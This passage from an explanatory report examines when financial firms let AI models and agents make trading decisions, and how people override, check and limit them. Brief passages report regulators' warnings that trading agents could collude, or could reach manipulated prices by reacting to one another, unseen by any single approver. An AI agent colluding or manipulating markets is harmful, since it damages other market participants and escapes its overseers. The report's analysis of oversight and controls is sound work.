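The human participants were in the middle on both measures. Much of the difference between people and large models probably comes from the rules, though Li and colleagues attribute it to temperament. The participants could invest only part of their money, while the agents had to stay fully invested, and buying and holding the shares also gave a high return with a large fall. When GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4 were allowed to invest only part of their money, their returns and losses both fell by more than half.

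The participants' early choices also usually matched their final action, while the models often reversed theirs at the last stage. Stability helps only if the early choice was good, and the participants may simply have stuck to their first impressions.

Li and colleagues used these observations to design TrustTrade, a system that collects reports from several language models and gives more weight to claims they agree on. In the 2024 simulation, this filter raised the average return from about 10% to 26%, but the largest fall also grew, from about 3% to 8%. The models' training data may have included how these shares moved in 2024, and the participants may have remembered it too. A further test avoided this problem by having the models make decisions day by day from 1 January to 18 February 2026, but it had no human group. Nobody in either test could override a model, so the study compares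 people with models but doesn't show whether people would have improved the models' trades.

### People with models

The best-known financial evidence for combining people with AI concerns stock analysts. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" from company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures. They compared its forecasts with those human analysts made for the same shares, then gave the analysts' forecasts to the AI as an additional input. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) gives the results of the published version, which covers 2001 to 2018:

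- The AI alone beat the analysts in 54.5% of forecasts.
- The combination avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's.

Combining the analysts with the AI produced a better forecast than the AI alone in 54.8% of cases, according to Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarises finance research. So adding the analysts made the forecast worse in about 45% of cases. The main benefit may be fewer very large errors.

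The analysts never saw the AI's forecast, so they could not override it. The combined model set the weight on their forecasts. This is good evidence that analysts' forecasts contain information that the AI's forecast lacks, but it doesn't show whether letting analysts overrule the AI would improve results. Their forecasts might be valuable as an input even if they would override the AI at the wrong moments.

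Experiments suggest that this worry is reasonable. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Combining people and AI tended to produce losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination also tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. Most current models are newer than these experiments, and stronger models could outperform people more often.

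More recent work suggests that how people use advice also matters. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. A firm could try this without changing its model.

### Lenders who could change the model's answer

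Lending also provides closer evidence on overrides. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that scores the credit of business customers for suppliers that let them pay later. A neural network produces a score and a recommended credit line for each customer. In November 2018 the researchers gave about half of 428 lenders, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering that line. The rest kept the old screen. Neither group knew about the experiment.

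The lenders with the slider moved away from the model 18% more than the control group did. Their total lending did not measurably change, so they moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

The improvement came mainly from private companies without social-media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with such accounts. In the 2019 draft, lenders with the slider had more late payments from customers that several lenders were competing for, but their total orders grew by 68% more than the control group's. These lenders may have accepted more credit risk to gain sales. According to the abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello,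 Down and Mehta, 2020), the effects were stronger in competitive markets.

Randomisation removes the selection problem in testing whether giving lenders more discretion improves their portfolios, but it doesn't show which individual overrides helped. Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. The control group could also sometimes depart from the model, in some firms with a manager's approval. Two months is a short time to judge credit, even for short-term loans like these.

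*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing each override with the model's own choice. At the Chinese small-business lender they studied, an AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers subtracted the estimated profit on the model's terms from the profit on the officer's terms.

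On average, the officers lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000. The median difference was almost zero, and the officers did better than the model in 52% of cases. Results varied widely, with the middle half of the loans spanning more than six percentage points. The average suggests that the officers cost their firm money, but a firm that looked only at the share of good overrides would think they were slightly helpful.

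In 61% of these cases, the officers had approved a loan that the model advised refusing. The company would not have made these loans if it had followed the model, so it is unclear what following the model would have earned on them. Chen and colleagues used the terms the model suggested even when it advised refusal. As a check, they substituted the average interest rate on recent loans and reached the same conclusions. But the sample contains only approved loans, so it leaves out any decisions, good or bad, to reject applicants the model recommended. The company had also brought officers back because its model was refusing too many applicants after the government capped interest rates, and profit per loan doesn't measure the value of the extra business.

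### When people know something the model doesn't

The evidence favours overrides most when a person has relevant information that the model lacks. Costello and colleagues found that lenders were more likely to have written notes about a customer when they had moved far from the model's recommendation. In the Chinese company, the officers added more value when their comments mentioned details such as an applicant's suppliers, family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. The effects were modest, at 3% to 13% of the standard deviation in the officers' contribution.

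This advantage may be smaller in trading. A lender can use what a borrower says in confidence, but a portfolio manager who trades on confidential company news may be breaking insider-trading law. Public news is safer to use, but other investors have it too, and prices may already reflect it. A manager has a better case for an override when the model lacks a specific piece of relevant information. For example, the fund's model uses only returns, so it can't account for an exchange's correction of a wrong price or a court ruling due tomorrow on a company the fund owns.

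Unprecedented events can give people a similar advantage, because a model has no past examples to learn from. In Cao and colleagues' study, analysts did relatively well with companies in financial distress. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds that try to avoid exposure to the overall share market. The two groups performed similarly from 2009 to 2020, but the systematic funds did especially badly in the COVID-19 crisis. This is weak evidence because it covers only one crisis, and the discretionary managers had never traded through a pandemic either.

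### Why people override at the wrong time

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than the alternative. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. This is a particular problem for models that give probabilities, because a well-calibrated model should be wrong in 30% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability. If the cases are independent, it will be wrong twice in a row 9% of the time, so a manager who stops using a model after two such mistakes will eventually abandon a good one.

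Automation bias is the opposite problem: people accept a model's output without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. Both problems can affect the same manager, who might approve everything on busy days and refuse everything in the week after a loss. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of a manager's judgement. A manager who overrides the model 5% of the time could be catching most of its errors or objecting at random.

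Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from receiving too many warnings. In Haase and Neuenkirch's test, 57% of the plain model's bear-market calls were false alarms. A manager who received those alerts every week would soon learn to ignore them and might miss a correct one. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader dismissed a long list of warnings before sending a mistaken order. Tiredness matters too. The Chinese loan officers contributed slightly less at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner.

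Loss aversion means that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It is one explanation for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. A manager may refuse a proposed sale because it would make a loss final, yet sincerely describe the decision as a long-term view.

Replacing the manager with a language model may not help. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated markets in which language models traded a single stock with each other. Across 14 models, the researchers found a strong disposition effect and price forecasts that relied heavily on recent returns. Price bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged these habits and larger when prompts encouraged them. A language model that reviews another model's trades may therefore share that model's biases.

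Fear for their career can also change a manager's decision, even when they understand the odds. The fund's threshold for selling is a 20% probability of turbulence. If the manager's boss would be equally angry about selling unnecessarily and failing to sell before turbulence, the manager's personal threshold is 50%. When the probability is between 20% and 50%, the manager has a reason to refuse a sale that would be good for the fund.

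Chen and colleagues found signs of such incentives. Officers added less value when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might still have had a weekly target to meet. They also added less when they had personal connections to the borrower or to the employee who had brought in the loan. After the company began to count defaults explicitly in the officers' evaluations in July 2024, most of these incentive problems became weaker and the officers' private information became more useful. But complexity and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about. Together, complexity and tiredness accounted for 38% of the statistical model's power to explain variation in the officers' contribution, compared with 10% for private information.

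### Loss of skill

People who rarely decide without a model may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) describes how this could affect junior staff. AI improves their work immediately, but it also does the searching, drafting and basic analysis through which they used to develop judgement. Their output can improve faster than their ability to work without help. Sisodia reviews existing research and has no new measurements, so the effect is plausible but not yet demonstrated in finance.

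Loan officers made the Chinese lender's decisions until 2020, and then the model made all of them until mid-2023. When the company wanted human judgement again, it hired new officers. A trading firm that needs experienced people during a crisis may not have time to hire them.

As a precaution, managers can form their own view on some cases before they see the model's output. This gives them practice and produces data on how good their judgement is.

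### Measuring overrides with a shadow portfolio

A shadow portfolio is a record of what the fund would have owned if it had always followed the model. If the model recommends selling $20 million of shares and the manager refuses, the shadow portfolio records the sale at a price available at the time and deducts realistic trading costs. It has the same risk limits as the real fund. It must use the version of the model that was live on that date, because a later version may have been trained on data about what happened next.

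Before overriding the model, the manager writes down the reason, the alternative position and the date when the firm will judge the result. A manager who writes the reason afterwards is likely to fit it to the outcome. Choosing the date in advance also prevents the manager from waiting until a bad override happens to recover.

The value of an override is then

(actual holding − shadow holding) × return on the shares − extra trading costs

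This invented record covers four overrides, each judged after 20 trading days. Both portfolios start each period with $40 million. Selling $20 million of shares costs $0.1 million, so refusing a sale saves that amount. The figures ignore the cost of buying the shares back later.

| Reason given in advance | Actual holding | Shadow holding | Return | Value of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall caused by one bank's problems | $40m | $20m | +3% | +$0.7m |
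| Volatility will pass quickly | $40m | $20m | −6% | −$1.1m |
| Election not in the model's data | $20m | $40m | −2% | +$0.3m |
| Volatility will pass quickly | $40m | $20m | +1% | +$0.3m |

Three of the four overrides made money, but together the four added only $0.2 million. All of that came from lower trading costs, since the real and shadow portfolios each lost $1.2 million before costs. The two overrides made in the belief that volatility would pass quickly lost a combined $0.8 million, so the firm might examine that reason more closely as more cases come in.

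The firm also has to allow for risk. In three of the four cases, the manager held more shares than the model proposed, and someone who always did this would look skilful in any rising market. The firm can compare the fund with a third portfolio that always holds the fund's average position ($35 million in this example) to help separate good timing from a habit of taking more risk. That portfolio would have lost $1.4 million before costs, slightly more than the fund did.

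Resetting the shadow portfolio after each override, as in the table, measures the effect of each override separately. A shadow portfolio that runs continuously measures their combined effect, including how one override changes the model's later proposals. A firm can keep both, but neither is reliable for orders large enough to move the market, because the recorded prices would have been different if the fund had traded.

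Four overrides are far too few to judge a manager. With a daily volatility of 1%, the return over 20 days has a standard deviation of about 4.5%, which is $0.9 million on a $20 million difference in holdings. If a manager's overrides really add $0.1 million each on average, the firm would need about 320 independent overrides before that average was twice its standard error, which would take 16 years at 20 a year. Pooling overrides from many managers is quicker, but it measures the group rather than any one manager.

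Scoring the manager's probabilities provides evidence sooner. For every proposal, the manager estimates the probability of turbulence before seeing the model's estimate. Suppose the manager's estimate is 20% and the model's is 55%. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.30 if the market stays calm, and 0.64 and 0.20 if turbulence follows. Because the scores cover accepted proposals as well as overridden ones, they avoid the selection problem for forecasts, and they can reveal when a manager accepts the model's output despite having good reasons to doubt it. They don't show whether the manager would act on a good forecast, so the firm still needs the shadow portfolio.

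A firm with many desks could also copy Costello and colleagues' design and give a random half of them wider authority to override the model for a year. That would measure the effect of the authority itself, including any extra attention people give when they know their decision counts.

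## Which decisions do firms give to models, and on what grounds?

Many financial firms now use AI agents, but few let them trade. The most detailed recent figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. In total, 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

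| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many firms have several kinds of agent. The 2% in the last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year.

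The sample includes insurers and other companies, some of which may have no trading desk, so the 9% is not a share of trading firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also says that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The 2% matches a figure from the regulators' 2024 survey, which Sisodia cites, but the earlier figure is the share of AI uses that firms described as fully autonomous. The newer one is a share of firms, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in two years.

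Other surveys give very different numbers. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Much of the gap between that 93% and the UK figure of 2% probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". If acting within predefined rules counted, the UK figure would be at least 46%. The meaning of "using agents" also varies. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, but more than half of those (29% of all firms) were only running pilots.

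Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% used AI agents in their operations and 25% were piloting them, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that firms used agents mainly to find data, draft documents, write software and run office processes, but also for some "trading-related activities". That phrase could cover anything from preparing a report on trades to placing them. A separate Hong Kong survey found that only 13% of institutions used agents, according to Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (2026). Large international groups are probably ahead of smaller local firms.

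### Named banks and hedge funds

The banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund managers Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网财经 relayed the report in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* summarises executives' remarks about AI at a conference in New York. Some of Citadel's investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that carry out research independently. Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to have it form an investment case on its own. Bridgewater is extending its AI research tools across the firm, though one of its partners called the security and operational risks of autonomous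 agents an unsolved problem. Greg Bond, the chief investment officer of Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to depend too heavily on AI's output.

Executives have a reason to sound careful in public, because clients pay these firms for human judgement. Human traders have an interest too, because their jobs are at stake. Those in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, and they may be right. A regulator's account is more useful here. Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

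### Programs that already trade

Sisodia notes that quantitative trading is decades older than language models. Some of the older programs make far more decisions in a day than any portfolio manager, so the claim that "AI does not trade here" can be true only of some systems.

When a firm uses an execution algorithm, a person decides to sell, say, $20 million of shares, and the program decides when to send each part of the order. In market making, the program also sets the prices. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same security at all times and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose its program offers to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01, for a profit of two cents on each pair of trades. If it has bought too many shares, it lowers both prices slightly to attract buyers and discourage sellers. If news lifts the share's value to $100.20 and the program is slow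 to react, faster traders buy at $100.01. The market maker then loses 19 cents a share, more than the profit on nine pairs of trades. Nobody could approve each price in time, so people set the largest position the program may build up, the smallest gap between its prices and the loss at which it must stop.

Some of these programs, such as Nasdaq's order timer, use machine learning. A bank could therefore truthfully say that AI does not decide its trades, even if a machine-learning model times thousands of orders.

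The newer agents differ mainly in how much a firm can specify beforehand. An execution algorithm has a short list of possible actions, such as sending an order, waiting or cancelling. A language-model agent with access to news, company documents and an order-entry program can choose its own sequence of steps, and its developers can't list every sequence in advance. This difference fits the Cambridge survey's explanation of where firms accept more autonomy. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* quotes the survey as saying that products with built-in rules and risk thresholds can earn trust in "well-defined, repeatable tasks".

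### Six grounds for delegation

Speed and volume are the oldest reasons for handing decisions to a program. If the fund divides its sale of $20 million into five-minute slots over a 6.5-hour trading day, a person spending one minute on each of the 78 slots would need 78 minutes. Speed matters most when delay has a predictable cost, as it does for a market maker with an outdated price. For many other decisions, speed matters less. If shares move by about 4% a day in a crisis, a typical one-hour move is about 1.6%, or $0.3 million on $20 million of shares. Waiting an hour therefore adds risk, but because the price could move in either direction, the wait has an expected cost only if the market is more likely to continue falling or a deadline for posting collateral is close.

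How easily a firm can check a decision depends on what it can test before the trade and measure afterward. Before the trade, code can test whether an order breaks a rule, such as a $20 million limit on the total of its pieces. After the trade, the firm can measure whether the decision was good, but this takes much longer for some decisions than for others. Suppose the cost of executing an order varies randomly between orders with a standard deviation of 0.3%, and a faulty update raises the average cost by 0.1%. The average over n orders has a standard error of 0.3% ÷ √n, so the increase is twice the standard error after 36 orders. A busy desk could notice it within days. A firm that hedges against a crash once every five years would need 180 years to collect 36 cases.

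How easily a decision can be reversed depends on the market as well as on the decision. In normal conditions, the fund would pay $0.2 million in trading costs to sell $20 million of shares and buy them back, plus or minus any change in price. If many other funds are selling at the same time, the same trades could cost several times as much.

The size of a possible loss is harder to judge than it looks, because a model repeats its mistakes. The relevant amount is

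loss per decision × number of decisions before someone notices

If a flaw costs the fund $8,000 a day, or 0.02% of its $40 million, hardly anyone would investigate. Over a year of 250 trading days, the flaw would cost $2 million. A single trade that lost $1 million would attract more attention, even though the loss is half as large.

Novelty, which is easy to confuse with difficulty, is the main reason to keep a person in charge. In the car-lending experiment, the algorithm's advantage was largest on complex loans, perhaps because it had learned from many earlier ones. A difficult decision with thousands of precedents may suit a model better than a simple one with none, because without precedents the firm cannot estimate how often the model would be wrong.

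### Five decisions

The table shows how these grounds apply to five decisions the fund might face. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and a firm might reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Decision | Time available | When a mistake shows | Cost of undoing it | Similar past cases | Reasonable division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing a $20m sale into smaller orders | Seconds | Within days | Low for unsent orders | Thousands | Model decides, within a fixed total |
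| Daily rebalancing | Hours | Weeks or months | Low on most days | Hundreds | Model acts, within a cap on trading |
| Hedging in a crisis | Minutes to hours | Often never clearly | High if others are selling | A handful | People agree the rule beforehand; model may start small |
| Raising a risk limit | Days | After a large loss | Low on paper, high once positions have grown | Few | People decide, using the model's analysis |
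| Entering a new market | Weeks or months | Perhaps years | High | None | People decide; model helps with research |

Order slicing is the easiest decision to give to a model. A person has already made the larger decision, to sell $20 million of shares. Each slot contains about $256,000 of those shares, so getting a price 0.1% worse than necessary in one slot costs about $256.

Rebalancing means trading back to target weights after prices have moved. It suits a program because the arithmetic is routine, but bad data can turn a routine trade into a large one. Suppose the fund holds 50 companies at $0.8 million each, and a data fault sets one share's price to zero. The holding appears to be worth nothing, so the program orders almost $0.8 million more of it. A rule that stops any trade above $100,000 in one company would catch this error without anyone reading the other 49 orders. The same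 rule would miss the $8,000-a-day flaw, and so would a manager who approved the list each morning, since each list would look normal. The manager's time is better spent comparing several months of results with what the targets should have produced.

In a crisis hedge, such as selling $20 million of share-index futures after an 8% fall, the need for speed favours the model, but the novelty of the situation and the difficulty of checking the decision favour a person. The fund can avoid much of this conflict by having people make most of the judgements in a calm month, when there is time to debate them. They can agree on the event that triggers a hedge, the contract to use and a maximum size. They could also let the model sell the first $5 million at once and require approval for the rest.

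Hedging rules, like VaR limits, can make a crisis worse if many funds follow similar ones. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous systems could worsen volatility and strain liquidity (the ability to trade without moving prices much), according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned the same month of herd-like trading by firms that rely on AI, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The fund can't test for this on its own past trades, so it should at least assume that getting out of a hedge will be expensive.

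Raising a risk limit allows larger positions, even though it looks like a minor change in a settings file. If the VaR limit rises from $1.5 million to $2 million, the largest position allowed at a daily volatility of 1% rises from $64.4 million to $85.8 million. The firm can restore the old limit in seconds, but it then has to sell any holdings that exceed it. Raising a limit is rarely urgent, and a limit doesn't really constrain a model that can raise it. The case for letting a model lower a limit is stronger, though automatic cuts can force sales at a bad moment.

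A fund that enters a new market, such as Indonesian government bonds, faces legal questions, needs new brokers and may wait a long time for a buyer when it wants to leave. It has no record of its own there, so it can't measure how well its model would do, and the decision to enter has too few precedents to hand over to the model. The fund could make that decision less drastic by starting with $500,000. After a year of small trades, some of the daily decisions would have enough precedents to hand over.

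### The delegation matrix

Sisodia's Decision Delegation Matrix has two criteria for giving a decision to a model: how serious and reversible the decision is, and how well someone can verify it independently.

| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious or hard to reverse** | Human-owned: AI finds information and prepares scenarios, and people decide | Co-decision: AI may recommend or prepare an action, but a person must sign it off and the firm keeps an audit trail |
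| **Less serious or easier to reverse** | Assist or experiment: people check the output before using it | Bounded execution: AI carries out selected actions within limits, with monitoring and a way to reverse them |

Most of the five decisions are easy to place in the matrix. Slicing and rebalancing belong under bounded execution, and entering a new market is human-owned. Raising a limit is probably a co-decision, since the risk team can recalculate the VaR itself. Under the matrix, a firm can also make a decision easier to delegate without improving the model. The fund's cap of $100,000 per company does this for rebalancing by strengthening verification and shrinking the possible loss.

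The crisis hedge fits the matrix less well. The matrix puts seriousness and reversibility on a single scale, but the hedge is a serious decision that, in futures, is fairly easy to reverse in an ordinary market. The matrix also ignores speed, so a firm that followed it literally would wait for a signature on a hedge that might be worthless by the time the signature came. It also leaves out operational resilience, roughly a firm's ability to keep going when systems fail, which Sisodia's own summary adds as a further condition for delegation.

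Sisodia uses the matrix to explain why firms can automate document summaries earlier than trading. In much of trading, however, firms were automating orders long before a program could write a usable summary. The matrix can explain this if it classifies each decision within a trade separately, but "trading" as a whole is too broad for any of the four boxes. Sisodia describes the matrix as a synthesis, not a regulatory standard, and nobody has yet tested whether firms that follow it lose less money.

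### Why a firm might keep a less accurate person in charge

All these grounds treat the person's knowledge as fixed. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans ask what happens if that knowledge depends on who has authority. Finding information takes effort, and a manager has little reason to make that effort if the findings can't change the decision.

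Suppose the fund's model is right on 80 of 100 proposals. The manager's research turns up decisive information on 30 of the 100, and the manager's own judgement is right on 60% of the other 70, or 42. Working alone, the manager would be right on 72 and looks like the worse decision-maker. But if the manager has the final say and follows the model whenever the research finds nothing decisive, 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86 decisions are right. If the model has the final say and the manager stops doing research, 80 are right.

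The benefit disappears if the manager is too confident. Each proposal the manager decides on a hunch instead of the model's output lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2. Once the manager does this on more than 30 of the 70 proposals, the fund would do better to let the model decide.

In Athey, Bryan and Gans's theory, an AI's choices match the firm's interests more closely than those of a person, who has preferences of their own. The firm weighs that advantage against the effort the person would stop making, and is more likely to give the person authority when it wants that effort. Under the theory, the firm may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or even choose a biased one, to keep the person working. A risk manager would have trouble defending that to a regulator, but the milder claim that people may stop checking a model that is nearly always right is plausible.

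The argument depends on whether the firm can reward research in another way. If it can pay the manager directly for useful information, the model could make the final decision using that information, which would also give 86 correct decisions without the danger of hunches. At the Chinese small-business lender, officers' private information became more useful after the company began to count defaults in their evaluations, although their formal authority hadn't changed. So pay can provide some of the incentive that authority provides in the theory. The argument also weakens if an AI agent can do the research, as some already do at Citadel. It is strongest for information that only a person can get, such as what a company's suppliers say in conversation.

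In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows less than a subordinate will often accept the subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has real authority even though the boss has formal authority.

Their model shows how this affects effort. Suppose getting a preferred project accepted is worth $100 to the subordinate. The boss independently works out which project is best with probability E, and the boss's choice also happens to suit the subordinate half the time. If the boss has formal authority, the subordinate's own research matters only when the boss has found nothing, so its value to the subordinate is

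100 × (1 − E)

If the subordinate has formal authority, the research always matters, but without it the subordinate could still have accepted the boss's choice. Its value is then

100 × (1 − 0.5 × E)

With E at 60%, research is worth $40 to the subordinate in the first arrangement and $70 in the second. If a trading model that has an answer 95% of the time replaces the boss, these values fall to $5 and $52.50. The more often the model has an answer, the more the manager's effort depends on having the final say.

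Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority also affects how to interpret the surveys. Suppose a manager receives 60 proposals a day, has time to examine 10 and approves the other 50 unexamined. The manager has formal authority over all 60, but the model, or whoever built it, has real authority over the 50. A survey would count this system as decision support, so the figure of 2% for UK firms with broadly autonomous agents may understate how many decisions AI effectively makes.

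Aghion and Tirole argue that having too much to check can help a boss, because subordinates who expect less interference show more initiative. A trading program doesn't provide this benefit, since it won't try harder when it is checked less. Some of the real authority may also lie outside the firm. In the UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

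### Should a person approve every action?

In her June speech, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that firms and regulators might need more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a possible change of approach, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

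An agent that takes 400 actions a day, including every search and calculation, would need more than three hours of a reviewer's time at 30 seconds per action. Ten such agents would need more than four full-time reviewers, and 30 seconds is too short to check a hedge. Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, called human review of every intermediate step unrealistic, according to The Standard. HK01 reports that the SFC wants controls in proportion to what a system may do and how much harm it could cause, and doesn't require approval of every action.

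Firms have made the same case. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants in the Bank's discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025 wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They may well be right, but their firms would save money if regulators asked for fewer approvals.

The case for keeping human approval is strongest for serious decisions. Kelvin Wong, the SFC's chair, argued in October 2026 that firms must keep real and effective human oversight of major decisions about clients' interests, investments, risk and compliance. Managers can't avoid responsibility by saying that the AI decided, as the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 reported in *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026). Requiring approval also gives managers a reason to keep looking for information, which monitoring decisions afterwards may not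 do.

Wong and Leung lead the same regulator, and their positions are compatible. Leung also warned that agents can compound errors over several steps, which is a reason to check an agent's work, but not necessarily at every step. If an agent prepares a hedge in 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the sequence without an error only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If a person then checks the final order and catches nine errors out of ten, the chance of sending a faulty order falls from 18% to about 2%. One careful review of the order catches most of the errors that 20 hurried ones would, provided that earlier mistakes are still visible at the end. If the agent used the wrong company's accounts in step three, the final order may still look sensible, so the reviewer needs to see the main inputs as well as the order.

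Both sides could accept this arrangement, and some firms already have a version of it. The 22% in the UK survey whose agents need approval only for certain actions have separated routine steps from consequential ones. The remaining disagreement is over where to draw that line. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of the consortium, which the Bank and the FCA run, suggested additional controls for unusual, high-impact uses of AI. These controls would be designed for the particular system, such as circuit breakers that stop it under conditions set in advance.

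Even a person who carefully reviews every order would miss some harms. In a Wharton School simulation described by 凤凰网财经, trading programs that did not communicate could still arrive at manipulated prices by repeatedly responding to one another. Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, also raised the possibility of collusion between trading agents, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Each order in such a pattern could look reasonable to the person approving it, because the evidence is spread across several firms' orders over many days. The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that risks will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as firms delegate more. An exchange or regulator that sees many firms' trades is more likely to find the pattern than a portfolio manager who approves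 orders at one firm.

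## How do risk managers check a model and limit its authority?

Before a portfolio manager acts on a model's output, other people at the firm should have decided what the model is for and assessed how much harm it could do and whether it works. They do this to limit model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Even an accurate model can cause harm if it is used for the wrong purpose. For example, the fund's regime model estimates the volatility of shares, so a risk manager who used its "turbulent" label to cut the limits on government bonds would be misusing it.

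Two official texts describe how banks should control this risk. One is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The other is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which three US regulators issued together in April 2026. Neither applies to a small investment fund, but any firm could copy the stages that both set out for managing a model.

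### From purpose to approval

A model starts with a written purpose. For the fund's model, it might be "to forecast turbulence over the next 20 trading days, in support of proposals to sell up to half the shares". A validator can judge a model only against a stated purpose, and having it in writing helps people notice when the model is used for something else.

The model then goes into an inventory, which under SS1/23 covers models in development, models in use and retired models. Each entry records the model's intended and actual use, its assumptions, the validation findings and the people responsible. It also records the model's operating boundaries, the range of data behind its estimates. If the largest daily move in the fund's data was 5%, a fall of 8% lies outside the boundaries, and the fund can require decisions on such a day to go straight to a person. A firm-wide inventory also shows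 which models depend on each other. If the same label feeds both the position-sizing program and the VaR limit, a fault in the label will affect both.

Next, the firm ranks its models by importance so it can focus most of its effort on those that could do the most harm. The US guidance bases a model's materiality on its exposure (for example, the size of the portfolio it affects) and its purpose. The PRA uses similar measures and adds a rating for complexity, which rises when a model is hard to explain or uses unstructured data such as social-media posts. The fund's regime model is fairly simple, but it belongs in the top tier because it can lead to the sale of half the portfolio. A bank that used the same model only for a client newsletter could reasonably put it in the bottom tier.

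Validation is a critical check of whether the model works as intended and where it fails. For the regime model, the validator would need to:

- question the design, for instance by testing whether a third state changes the results;
- vary the settings to see how far the stated probabilities move;
- recalculate the output with separately written code, and confirm that the live system uses filtered probabilities;
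- compare past forecasts with outcomes to check calibration, and with a simpler rival such as recent volatility.

The US guidance calls the approach behind this work "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can also bring about changes. Besides expertise and independence, they need enough standing in the organisation to be heard, because a validator without it may write an accurate report that nobody acts on.

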